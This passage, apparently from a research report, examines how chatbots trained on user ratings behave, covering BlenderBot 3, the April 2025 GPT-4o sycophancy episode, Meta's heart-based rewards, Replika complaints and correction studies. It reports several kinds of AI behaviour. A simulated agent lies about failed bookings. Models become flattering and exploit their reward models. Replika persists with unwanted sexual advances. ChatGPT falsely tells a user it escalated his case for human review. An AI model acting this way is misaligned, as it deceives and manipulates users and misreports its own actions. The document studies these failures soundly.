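The other remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better, but unevenly. In the settings about harmful habits and politics, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned the behaviour from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. The filter had removed the lies, but gentle discouragement still earned better ratings than admitting an error.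 None of the changes tested, which were rewording the filter's instructions, making it stricter and using the rejected conversations as bad examples, solved the problem in every setting.

Users can also corrupt feedback deliberately to make a model behave badly, so a developer can't assume that every rating is sincere.

### What simulated users can show

Simulated users let researchers record the truth behind every rating, repeat a year of training many times, and test dangerous advice without hurting anybody. They work well for showing what a training method will do if users behave in a certain way. Williams and colleagues' result requires only a small group of people who reward harmful replies, and a chatbot with millions of users very likely has some.

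These tests can't show how many such people there are, or how often real customers thank an agent that has failed them, because the researchers chose those numbers or left them to another language model. Williams and colleagues say their setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic because the simulated users always enjoyed it. Kongsilp wrote the polite shopper, and the instructions behind the improved program included an example almost identical to one of that shopper's goodbyes, so that example partly explains the program's success in the shop.

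The simulations also end before users discover the consequences. A real traveller would find out at the airport that there was no booking, and a rating collected then would count against the lie, as later ratings counted against bad purchases in Liang and colleagues' experiment. But someone encouraged to gamble by a chatbot may never connect the loss with the advice. Williams and colleagues decided against testing this on real people because it would be expensive and ethically difficult.

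## Chatbots retrained on feedback from their users

Companies with popular chatbots train them on feedback from real people, and Meta and OpenAI have published accounts of the results. Only the oldest account, on a Meta chatbot from 2022, reports both how often users flagged messages as inappropriate and how often other people agreed.

### A chatbot built to collect complaints

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The model is now outdated, but Meta built it partly to gather feedback for retraining and released the data. In the cases described here, no company has released such data for a large commercial chatbot. Adults in the United States could chat with BlenderBot 3 about anything if they agreed to terms allowing Meta to release conversations for research.

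*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on every message. A thumbs-down opened a list of five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

Before showing a message, the bot checked it with a safety classifier and a list of banned words, and changed the subject if the message failed either check. Users could therefore flag only what these filters had missed.

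Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed the first three and a half months of a chatbot's use, which produced 227,637 conversations and about 2.8 million bot messages. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge thousands of these messages, with three people judging each one and the majority deciding.

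| Users' reaction to the bot's message | Share of all bot messages | Rated good by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 2.3% | 89.7% |
| None | About 95.5% | 82.5% |
| "Off topic" | 0.8% | 38.4% |
| "Inappropriate" | 0.1% | 45.8% |
| "Nonsensical" | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| "Other" | 0.2% | 70.5% |

Crowdworkers rated flagged messages good much less often than unflagged ones, so the flags were informative. But they saw nothing wrong with nearly half of the messages that users had called inappropriate.

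### How many inappropriate messages users caught

Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, which would be about 30,000 of the 2.8 million. Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate, and crowdworkers rated 54.2% of those, or about 1,230, as bad. Users therefore flagged at most about 4% of the inappropriate messages.

That is a ceiling because some of the 1,230 were probably bad for another reason, such as making no sense. The 1.1% comes from roughly 6,000 messages, of which only about 70 were inappropriate, so chance alone could put the ceiling anywhere from 3% to 5%. The calculation also misses any offended users who picked a different reason from the list.

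The crowdworkers could also be wrong, since a remark that hurts the person in the conversation can look harmless to three strangers. But even if all 2,272 flags were right, users would have caught only about 7.5% of the 30,000.

These figures are very close to the invented ones in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, where users flagged 5% of the bad outputs and half of the flags were wrong. Other products may have worse figures, because BlenderBot's website had a permanent banner telling visitors that their feedback could improve the bot, and 31% of them gave some.

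Users' flags were least useful in the conversations where the bot behaved worst. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met this definition. In those conversations, 2.4% of the bot's messages were inappropriate, compared with 0.59% in the rest. Yet users flagged messages as inappropriate at nearly the same rate in both (0.104% and 0.099%). Many of the people in the adversarial conversations were goading the bot, so they had little reason to flag the inappropriate replies they were trying to get.

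The number of such people depends on more than the model. Before the launch, Meta tested the bot on a small group recruited through advertisements, who behaved much better than users did after the launch. After the press coverage, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive.

### Screening out hostile raters

Some of these visitors might also rate messages dishonestly, for instance by giving a thumbs-up to an insult. Shuster and colleagues describe a way to detect these users. The software trains a model on part of the feedback and uses it to predict the labels in the rest. If a user's labels differ from the predictions too often, the software discards that user's feedback. This works better than checking each label separately because a person who mislabels one message on purpose usually mislabels others.

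The researchers tested it on a dataset in which half of the users were trolls. Ordinary training on all the labels gave an error rate of 31%. Removing suspicious labels one by one lowered it to 19%, and removing suspicious users as well lowered it to 12%. Knowing exactly which users were trolls would have lowered it to 8%.

The gain on BlenderBot's real feedback was much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to predict whether a message was good. Screening out insincere feedback raised the model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Most of the feedback was apparently sincere, even in adversarial conversations, so there was less to remove.

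This software cannot distinguish a troll from a user who often disagrees with the majority, and neither test measured the harm of screening out such users. For example, Kumar and colleagues found that people who had been targets of toxic posts called more comments toxic than others did. A developer who discards unusual raters could lose some of the people best at noticing a particular kind of insult.

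### Two thousand paid judgements against 80,000 thumbs

The crowdworkers' judgements were far more useful per label than the users' reactions. A reward model trained on about 80,000 user reactions reached 80.7% accuracy, while one trained on only 1,931 crowdworkers' judgements reached 82.5%. With ten times as many crowdworkers' judgements, accuracy rose to 88.8%, and adding all the users' reactions raised it by another 0.1 percentage points.

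This comparison favours the crowdworkers, because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages, and the test included only messages on which all three labellers agreed. But on a separate test of whether messages were safe, the reward model trained on users' feedback also did worse than the one trained on paid judgements (79.4% against 90.4%).

### How the Cringe loss discourages a bad reply

Xu and colleagues used these labels to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Teaching a model to imitate good replies is straightforward, because ordinary training raises the probability of each token in them. For bad replies, the team used a method called the Cringe loss. At every token of a bad reply, the software picks another token that the model considers likely at that point and compares the two scores:

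loss = −log σ(score of the alternative − score of the bad token)

Here σ is the same curve that a reward model uses to turn score differences into probabilities. Suppose the reply begins "You are an" and the model gives "idiot" a score of 3 and "expert" a score of 1. The loss is 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the loss drops to 0.13, and the model is less likely to continue with "idiot" and more likely to continue with "expert".

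The method punishes every token in the bad reply, including harmless ones such as "You", and the alternative is only another guess by the same model. It therefore needs a lot of examples, and users had reacted to fewer than one message in twenty. So the team also had a reward model label all the other messages as good or bad. They compared several versions on a small model with 3 billion parameters:

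| Source of the labels | Replies that the reward model rated good | Word overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' thumbs, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Reward model trained on thumbs, paid judgements and safety data | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round on the new model's own replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

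Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped little, but once a reward model had used those ratings to label all the messages, most of the improvement was possible without paid judgements. The same reward model produced the scores in the middle column and the labels for the last two rows, which gives those rows an advantage.

### Where the gain in safety came from

The improvement in general quality did not make the small model safer. The team tested it on conversations ranging from harmless to very hostile and judged its replies with an updated safety classifier.

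| Training of the small model | Safe replies, harmless conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations | Replies rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Good and bad labels from the reward model | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, plus penalties for unsafe replies | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| The same labels, plus one stock refusal | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same labels, plus varied refusals, penalised where unneeded | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |

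Training on good and bad labels did not make the model safer overall, and made it slightly less safe with the most hostile users. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the reward model used a single score for safety and everything else that makes a message good, and because some of the messages labelled good were unsafe.

Only penalising unsafe replies made the model incoherent, because it learned what to avoid but not what to say instead. When it had a single stock refusal to imitate, it changed the subject even in harmless conversations. The version that worked learned to mention the topic when refusing, and not to refuse in harmless conversations.

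Users' flags played almost no part in this last step. The safety classifier, trained on public safety datasets and paid judgements of BlenderBot's messages, chose the unsafe examples. The near-perfect scores came from the same classifier, and people might have graded the result more harshly. The update also made the classifier far better at judging BlenderBot's own conversations but worse on one public test, where its score fell from 86 to 79.

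The team trained the full-sized model, with 175 billion parameters, in three rounds, using the combined labels from the reward model and the safety classifier. Crowdworkers then compared old and new replies in 213 harmless conversations. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the share of inappropriate ones fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. On the live website, users flagged 0.15% of the old model's messages as inappropriate and 0.07% of the new one's.

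Both results are improvements, but small ones. The live comparison covered 957 conversations. If these were as long as the earlier ones, the two percentages represent perhaps a dozen flags in total. Nobody trained a full-sized model on users' feedback alone, so the drop in inappropriate replies can't be attributed to the flags.

The flags may have helped indirectly, by narrowing down what paid reviewers had to read. Crowdworkers checked all 2,272 messages that users had called inappropriate, but only a tiny sample of the unflagged ones. A flagged message was up to 50 times as likely to be inappropriate as a random one.

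### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT, which gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a more direct role in training. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many of these replies would pass a filter for insults or threats but are inappropriate for somebody in a crisis.

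OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to the chatbot's memory of the user and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy.

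Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering one 0.4 points higher. If only one new signal is added, the frank answer still leads by 0.6 points, but if all three are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training pushes the model towards it.

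OpenAI's tests before the release failed to stop the update. The automatic test results looked good, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused on malicious users, while flattery mostly harms users without bad intentions. In an A/B test, the small group that received the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

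The A/B test correctly showed that users liked the model. But the update had partly trained the model to win their approval, so a test of approval was especially unlikely to reveal the problem.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback thus helped both to cause the episode and to end it, and the same person can give a thumbs-up to a single flattering answer and complain after three days of flattery.

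OpenAI's two published explanations of the flattery differ on whether its use of thumbs ratings was new. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback and presents the ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. The later one describes the reward based on thumbs ratings as new in this update. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before, but it didn't explain how. It also didn't publish the weight of the new reward or test the update without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

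### What OpenAI has said since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities, because one default can't suit 500 million people a week.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's later fix. The company collected conversations that resembled real use, scored the model's replies directly for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

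That drop in sycophancy is the clearest reported reduction in a kind of inappropriate output in any of these cases, and it came from defining and measuring the fault. The figures are relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy still was. A model trained to lower a score will also tend to do well when it is graded with a similar one. The model was less sycophantic, but it did significantly worse than GPT-4o on OpenAI's tests for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers considered the exploitation failures mild.

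The card's section on sycophancy doesn't state whether thumbs ratings still count towards the reward, but OpenAI does still train on what users do. The GPT-5 component that chooses which model answers a request is trained continuously on signals that include how often users switch models and which responses they prefer.

User feedback continued to influence the chatbot's tone. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes a company announcement that GPT-5 would become warmer because people had found it too formal. OpenAI said the model would use small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The person who posted the announcement disliked seeing "Great question!" in replies.

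For conversations with people in distress, OpenAI relied on specialists instead of user feedback. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, which OpenAI says led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. Using specialists makes sense because a person in distress may give a thumbs-up to a reply that an expert would want to prevent.

### What happens when hearts become a reward

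OpenAI never published how much weight it gave the thumbs ratings, but Meta published the weight it gave user feedback in a similar experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its general assistant, Meta AI, to earn heart reactions. Users leave a heart by holding a finger on a message, and only about 0.1% of messages get one.

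The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). The hearts score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the three versions of the assistant. In a live test with at least a million requests per version, the 0.1 version got 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version got 28% more than the 0 version.

The training lowered the assistant's scores for helpfulness and safety in tests before the release, although Han and colleagues write in their summary that it maintained both. Helpfulness fell further when hearts were given more weight, while the drop in safety was similar in both versions. The tone also became noticeably more bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, the assistant began ending its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

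The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart after being refused. The team tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. OpenAI described the same arrangement, in which one signal limits the effect of another, and it works only while the signals' weights stay in balance.

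Meta picked hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. Keeping users is good for Meta, but people can return to a chatbot for bad reasons.

### Why CharacterFlywheel stopped short of training on thumbs

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another Meta team, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models to predict whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment.

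Nie and colleagues decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs learns to give a long answer immediately instead of asking.
- **Ending bias.** Users tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and compliments are common, so the model learns to flatter. The team linked this to the ChatGPT episode.
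- **Uneven ratios.** The mix of positive and negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A reward model can predict the rating from the activity without judging the reply.
- **Confounding context.** A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the rating of the latest reply, and the reward model picks up on the mood.

Delayed feedback is a particular problem when training a chatbot to be tactful. It is useful for an assistant to ask whether a bereaved colleague needs to hear about the deadline today, but users will rarely give that question a thumbs-up. Microsoft's guidelines advise systems to ask when they are unsure what the user wants, and training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would discourage such questions.

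These biases arise because users are rating the conversation, the activity or the goodbye when the developer assumes they are rating the reply. The screening that Meta used for BlenderBot wouldn't remove the biases, because these users are neither careless nor hostile.

### How version 12 failed

Before each release, the team used two reward models to compare the new version's replies with the previous version's. One reward model was trained on users' conversations and the other on conversations inside the company. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of the comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% under the reward model trained on users' conversations, but only 43.7% under the other.

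In the live test, version 12 barely changed the number of people using the characters (+0.05%), and those who used them engaged less (−2.9%). Its replies were also full of emojis. The team concluded that training had exploited mistakes in the reward model, as in the laboratory experiments where a "gold" score rose and then fell. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Later versions again improved on their predecessors.

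Nie and colleagues cite this failure as one reason not to train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is weaker evidence than the four biases, because they blame a reward model fitted too closely to users' conversations and don't isolate the effect of the ratings.

The team still uses two of the signals when it prepares training examples. It generates several replies to a real message, ranks them, and keeps the best one if its score is high enough. The predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation now count as extra scores in this ranking. They can only influence the choice among replies that already exist, which limits how much they can change the model, but they can still lead to a slightly more flattering reply being chosen each time.

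Correcting the reward doesn't remove every unwanted behavior either. In one experiment, researchers kept all emojis out of the reward model's input, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### What the engagement figures leave out

CharacterFlywheel was meant to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did so in week-long A/B tests. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them. Both figures also rise with unhealthy use, such as a lonely person talking to a character until three in the morning.

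According to the report, the share of unnecessary refusals on users' messages fell from over 20% to under 5%. Preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18% on the company's own test conversations, and positive replies rose from about 45% to 60%. Needless refusals and lectures can be inappropriate too, so these changes are improvements for many users.

Nie and colleagues do not track the number of unsafe replies across versions. A fall in needless refusals could mean that a model has become better at recognising harmless requests, or that it refuses less of everything, including harmful requests. The team used classifiers to block unsafe messages from both users and characters, and testers tried to provoke each version into bad behaviour before its release. However, the report gives no results from these safeguards that would show whether the characters became safer.

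The most convincing improvement in suitability was in the language of replies. The model had often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The team collected examples from real conversations, added comparisons to correct the reward model's bias towards English, and retrained. The failure rate on a deliberately hard test fell from 75% to 1.5%. Users' conversations were essential to this, but staff had identified the fault and decided what a good reply was.

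### Who decided what counted as good

| Chatbot | How feedback entered the training | What rose | Inappropriate output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3x | Thumbs and paid judgements trained the reward model | Replies rated good, from 85.3% to 94.4% | Fell from 1.3% to 0.4% in a small test |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs as an additional reward | Approval in an A/B test | More sycophancy, by an unpublished amount |
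| Meta AI | Hearts as an additional reward | Hearts, by up to 28% | Safety scores fell |
| CharacterFlywheel | Thumbs-up and continued chats as extra scores in a ranking | Engagement, in seven of eight versions | No rate of unsafe replies |

In every case in the table and in OpenAI's later work where inappropriate output fell, someone other than the user had defined it: crowdworkers for BlenderBot, OpenAI through its own scoring for GPT-5, and mental health experts for conversations about distress. Making users' approval the goal raised approval, but other qualities got worse. These are four different products from different years, so the pattern is not proof, but it is what the calculations and laboratory tests suggest would happen.

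Even the A/B tests may overstate how much better the replies became. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change what they ask in response to the chatbot they have. A model can therefore raise its average rating without improving its reply to any given request, by steering users towards requests it handles well. For instance, it could end each answer with an offer of an easy next task. A version of Meta AI that draws people into cheerful small talk would get more hearts in the same way.

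Giving both versions the same fixed set of requests removes this effect, as OpenAI did in its offline test for sycophancy. But a fixed set contains only what people asked the old model, so it misses the requests they will make once they have had time to discover what the new one can do. To find out whether feedback made a chatbot less hurtful, a developer would need both kinds of test, with people judging the replies for harm in each.

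## Audits, conversation logs and complaints about whether objecting works

Users who object to a reply want to know whether it will happen again, and a company can't settle that by showing that a new model gets better ratings on average. Researchers outside the companies have studied this question using audits, app reviews, interviews and chat logs. The best-controlled tests are of YouTube, whose buttons for unwanted videos serve much the same purpose as a chatbot's thumbs-down.

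### Two audits of the same buttons

YouTube users can mark a recommendation as "Not interested", choose "Don't recommend channel", dislike a video, or remove it from their watch history. *Does this button work?* describes how Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested all four options with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. It randomly assigned each volunteer's button to send YouTube one of the four signals or, as a placebo, nothing.

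In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, about 6,100 volunteers rejected at least one video between December 2021 and June 2022, with an average of about five each. Research assistants then compared more than 44,000 pairs, each consisting of a rejected video and a later recommendation. They called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead of people. In August 2022, 139 accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, so that YouTube would recommend more on that topic. Each account then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers compared the top ten recommendations before and after.

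| Action | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla's volunteers) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (automated accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |

"Not interested" had very little effect for Mozilla's volunteers, but it removed nearly all the unwanted videos from the automated accounts' homepages. Videos critical of religion, for example, fell from 42% of homepage recommendations to 2%.

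### Why one audit found 11% and the other 88%

The automated accounts clicked 40 times in one sitting and did nothing else. Few real users would click that persistently. Mozilla's volunteers clicked a few times over several months and kept using YouTube, so some of them probably watched videos like the ones they had rejected.

The audits also measured recommendations in different places. Liu and colleagues found their large reductions on the homepage, but no action had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video that was already playing. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* also reports weaker effects beside videos than on the homepage, and its overall figures combine the two.

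Mozilla also used a stricter standard. For example, it counted a failure if a volunteer rejected a video about the scariest endings of horror films and YouTube later recommended one about the scariest opening scenes. Mozilla concedes that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole subject. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The automated accounts show that enough clicks can nearly remove an entire topic from the homepage.

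A less likely explanation is that the buttons' effect fades over time. The automated accounts checked their recommendations right after the last click, whereas Mozilla followed some volunteers for months. But the effect didn't change much over those months.

The differences in design don't explain why the ranking of the buttons changed. In the automated audit, "Don't recommend channel" removed nearly everything from the blocked channels, but other channels on the same topic replaced them. Mozilla's volunteers benefited more from this button than from any other, even when the researchers counted only videos from different channels. Mozilla could only guess why. The 88% is an average over only 20 accounts, with ten homepage recommendations each.

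Tubefilter (2022) gives the rates of bad recommendations behind Mozilla's 11% figure as 39% with the placebo and 35% with "Not interested". These rates apply only to the pairs that the assistants rated, most of which were chosen to cover a wide range of similarity, so they don't show how common bad recommendations were overall. Mozilla estimated that about 2.3% of all recommendations in the placebo group were bad.

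Neither result helps people who don't know about the buttons. In Liu and colleagues' survey of American adults who use YouTube, 44% hadn't known that "Not interested" existed. Mozilla's more visible button roughly doubled feedback, from 37 to 80 items per 1,000 videos watched. That difference was statistically significant only when Mozilla excluded a few people who gave a great deal of feedback.

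### Removing a video and changing a reply

YouTube recommends existing videos, each of which belongs to a channel, so the software can exclude a channel the user rejects and an auditor can check whether it reappears. In Mozilla's study, even this simple rule didn't always hold. When the button asked YouTube to block the channel, about 0.1% of later recommendations still came from it, compared with about 0.4% in the placebo group.

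Because a chatbot writes a new reply every time, there is no fixed item to block, and a filter or retraining has to generalise from the reply the user rejected. Auditing is also harder, because two replies can be hurtful in the same way without sharing a sentence.

Chatbot users can explain what was wrong in their own words and get a new reply at once, while YouTube users have to wait and see what turns up. It is unclear whether the explanation has any effect after that reply.

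### Replika users who said no

Replika is a companion chatbot, an AI character that acts as a friend or partner. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews of Replika, written between 2017 and 2023, and narrowed them down to 800 complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour.

In 177 of the complaints (22.1%), people described sexual behaviour that persisted, often after they had told the chatbot "no" or "stop". In 85 (10.6%), they described controls that had failed. Some users had repeatedly downvoted the messages. Others had chosen a non-romantic relationship in the settings, and one of them still got advances from a character set up as a brother.

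The reviews are good evidence that the controls sometimes failed, but these percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often objecting fails. Someone whose downvote worked has little reason to write a review about it, and the researchers kept only negative reviews. The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of all the reviews collected. That figure may understate the problem, because people can delete an app without reviewing it, and the researchers left out very short and very long reviews. They also used GPT-3.5 to pick out the relevant reviews and checked only those it picked, so they wouldn't have noticed any it missed.

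Replika's chief executive wrote that by August 2021 it ran on an in-house model tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues think the switch to this less constrained model may have contributed to a rise in complaints. If most people who rated messages enjoyed the flirting, training on their ratings would have encouraged it for everyone, but nobody outside the company can check whether this happened. The company may also have had a commercial reason to keep the behaviour. In 93 complaints, people described sexual or romantic advances used as marketing, often followed by an offer of a paid subscription.

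Complaints dropped markedly after Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' data and the company restricted erotic role-play. The timing suggests that pressure from a regulator and the press worked where users' downvotes hadn't. But the restriction also affected users who wanted the role-play. Relationship settings that worked could have served both groups.

### Seven ways to correct a companion

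In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024) studied what people do when an AI companion makes sexist, racist or otherwise discriminatory remarks. They collected 77 complaints from social media and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct a companion, asking them to try again while thinking aloud.

They used seven methods. Some undid, regenerated or rewrote the reply, and some gave it a low rating. Others reasoned with the companion, tried gentle persuasion or got angry at it. Some edited the character's description, and some stepped out of the role-play with a note in brackets, such as a request not to repeat the remark.

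Undoing a reply helped only briefly, and one participant said the companion would always say something unpleasant again before long. Undoing also erased part of the companion's memory, which hurt people who had grown attached to the companion. The bracketed notes produced a quick apology but little more.

Participants generally thought patient explanation had the most lasting effect. All 20 sometimes thought of the companion as a child who learns from how people treat it. But one participant, who had made a character gentler over many conversations, said the same character would still make discriminatory remarks to a new account. The gentler behaviour evidently depended on that user's chat history.

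The same participant was one of two who argued with a companion for hours and failed to change it. Fan and colleagues report that both suffered significant psychological harm. A user who tries to talk a companion out of its prejudices may read dozens of bad messages, compared with one when a filter fails.

Nine participants gave low ratings, some of them hoping to help other users also, but they could not find out whether the ratings helped. All the results are participants' impressions, and nobody counted the discriminatory remarks before and after. The researchers recruited people who had complained publicly and used companions for at least five hours a week, so casual users may give up sooner or switch to another character.

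### Telling the chatbot is not the same as reporting it

When eBay's test users imagined a serious fault, some wanted to raise it with the chatbot itself. A 2025 case shows how that can go wrong. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the more than one million words of transcripts.

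Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that once Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. When Brooks doubted this, it insisted, and a few hours later it added that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

All of this was false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. The model had produced a believable answer to a request for help, as it would to any other request.

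An objection typed into the chat becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next reply, while a report has to reach a system or a person at the company outside the chat. A user can do either without the other, and a chatbot's claim that it filed a report doesn't prove that one exists. Developers could reduce the confusion by giving the chatbot an accurate list of its abilities, as Adler recommends, or by connecting it to a reporting form that returns a case number.

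Brooks then sent a real report to OpenAI's support team, but that didn't help much either. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he protested that he was reporting psychological harm, he got a general message about false answers that advised him to give bad responses a thumbs-down. He sent more detail, including files of excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone had looked into it.

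This is one extreme case, and its million words of evidence make it unusually well documented. According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts. Software could therefore have identified the conversation without a distressed user having to find the right form.

### Corrections in 249,834 Claude conversations

Complaints provide little information about ordinary chats in which someone objects and gets a better answer. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from April and May 2026. To protect privacy, the Stanford University researchers never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they received only grouped results.

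They found friction, which they define as anything that slows the user down, in 49.7% of the conversations. This includes vague requests and files that Claude couldn't open, so the figure is far higher than the rate of inappropriate output, which they don't report. The user's side caused 19.4% of the friction, the model's side 38.6%, and both together 42.0%. Anthropic had removed up to 5% of the material for breaking its usage policies, which may have included some of the worst exchanges.

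Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Some corrections were followed by progress more often than others:

| What the user did | Conversations in which the friction proved productive |
|---|---|
| Challenged Claude's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Probed for a misunderstanding, for example with a question (all types) | 67.1% |
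| Repaired the misunderstanding directly (all types) | 61.8% |

Rewording the same request was less successful, and 19.8% of the conversations where users tried it made no progress. This fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that models revise a reply much better when the complaint explains how to fix it. For the tactless condolence email, "leave out the deadline, her father has just died" should work better than "try again".

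The table doesn't prove that, though, because how people correct Claude depends on the problem. A wrong date is easy to point out and fix, while someone may reword a request several times because Claude can't do the task at all.

"Productive" also means only that Claude judged the friction to have led to progress, such as a clearer request or a better output. If a sycophantic model dropped a correct answer when challenged, that could look like progress. Shao and colleagues also counted pressuring Claude to get past a refusal as active recovery, although some refusals protect other people.

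Checking Claude's judgements was difficult. For each question, the researchers compared its answers with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public chat collection. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the questions until they matched on all ten conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions in its programme for outside researchers worked well on WildChat but gave misleading categories for Claude's conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad result that most users push back when something goes wrong, often with some success.

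### How long a correction lasts

Shao and colleagues measured success within a single conversation. Correcting the model in a conversation doesn't change its weights, so a new conversation starts without the user's objection unless the product has saved it as a memory or a setting. Even within one chat, other text the model has been given, such as the description of a sexist character or an instruction to flirt, can weaken the objection's effect.

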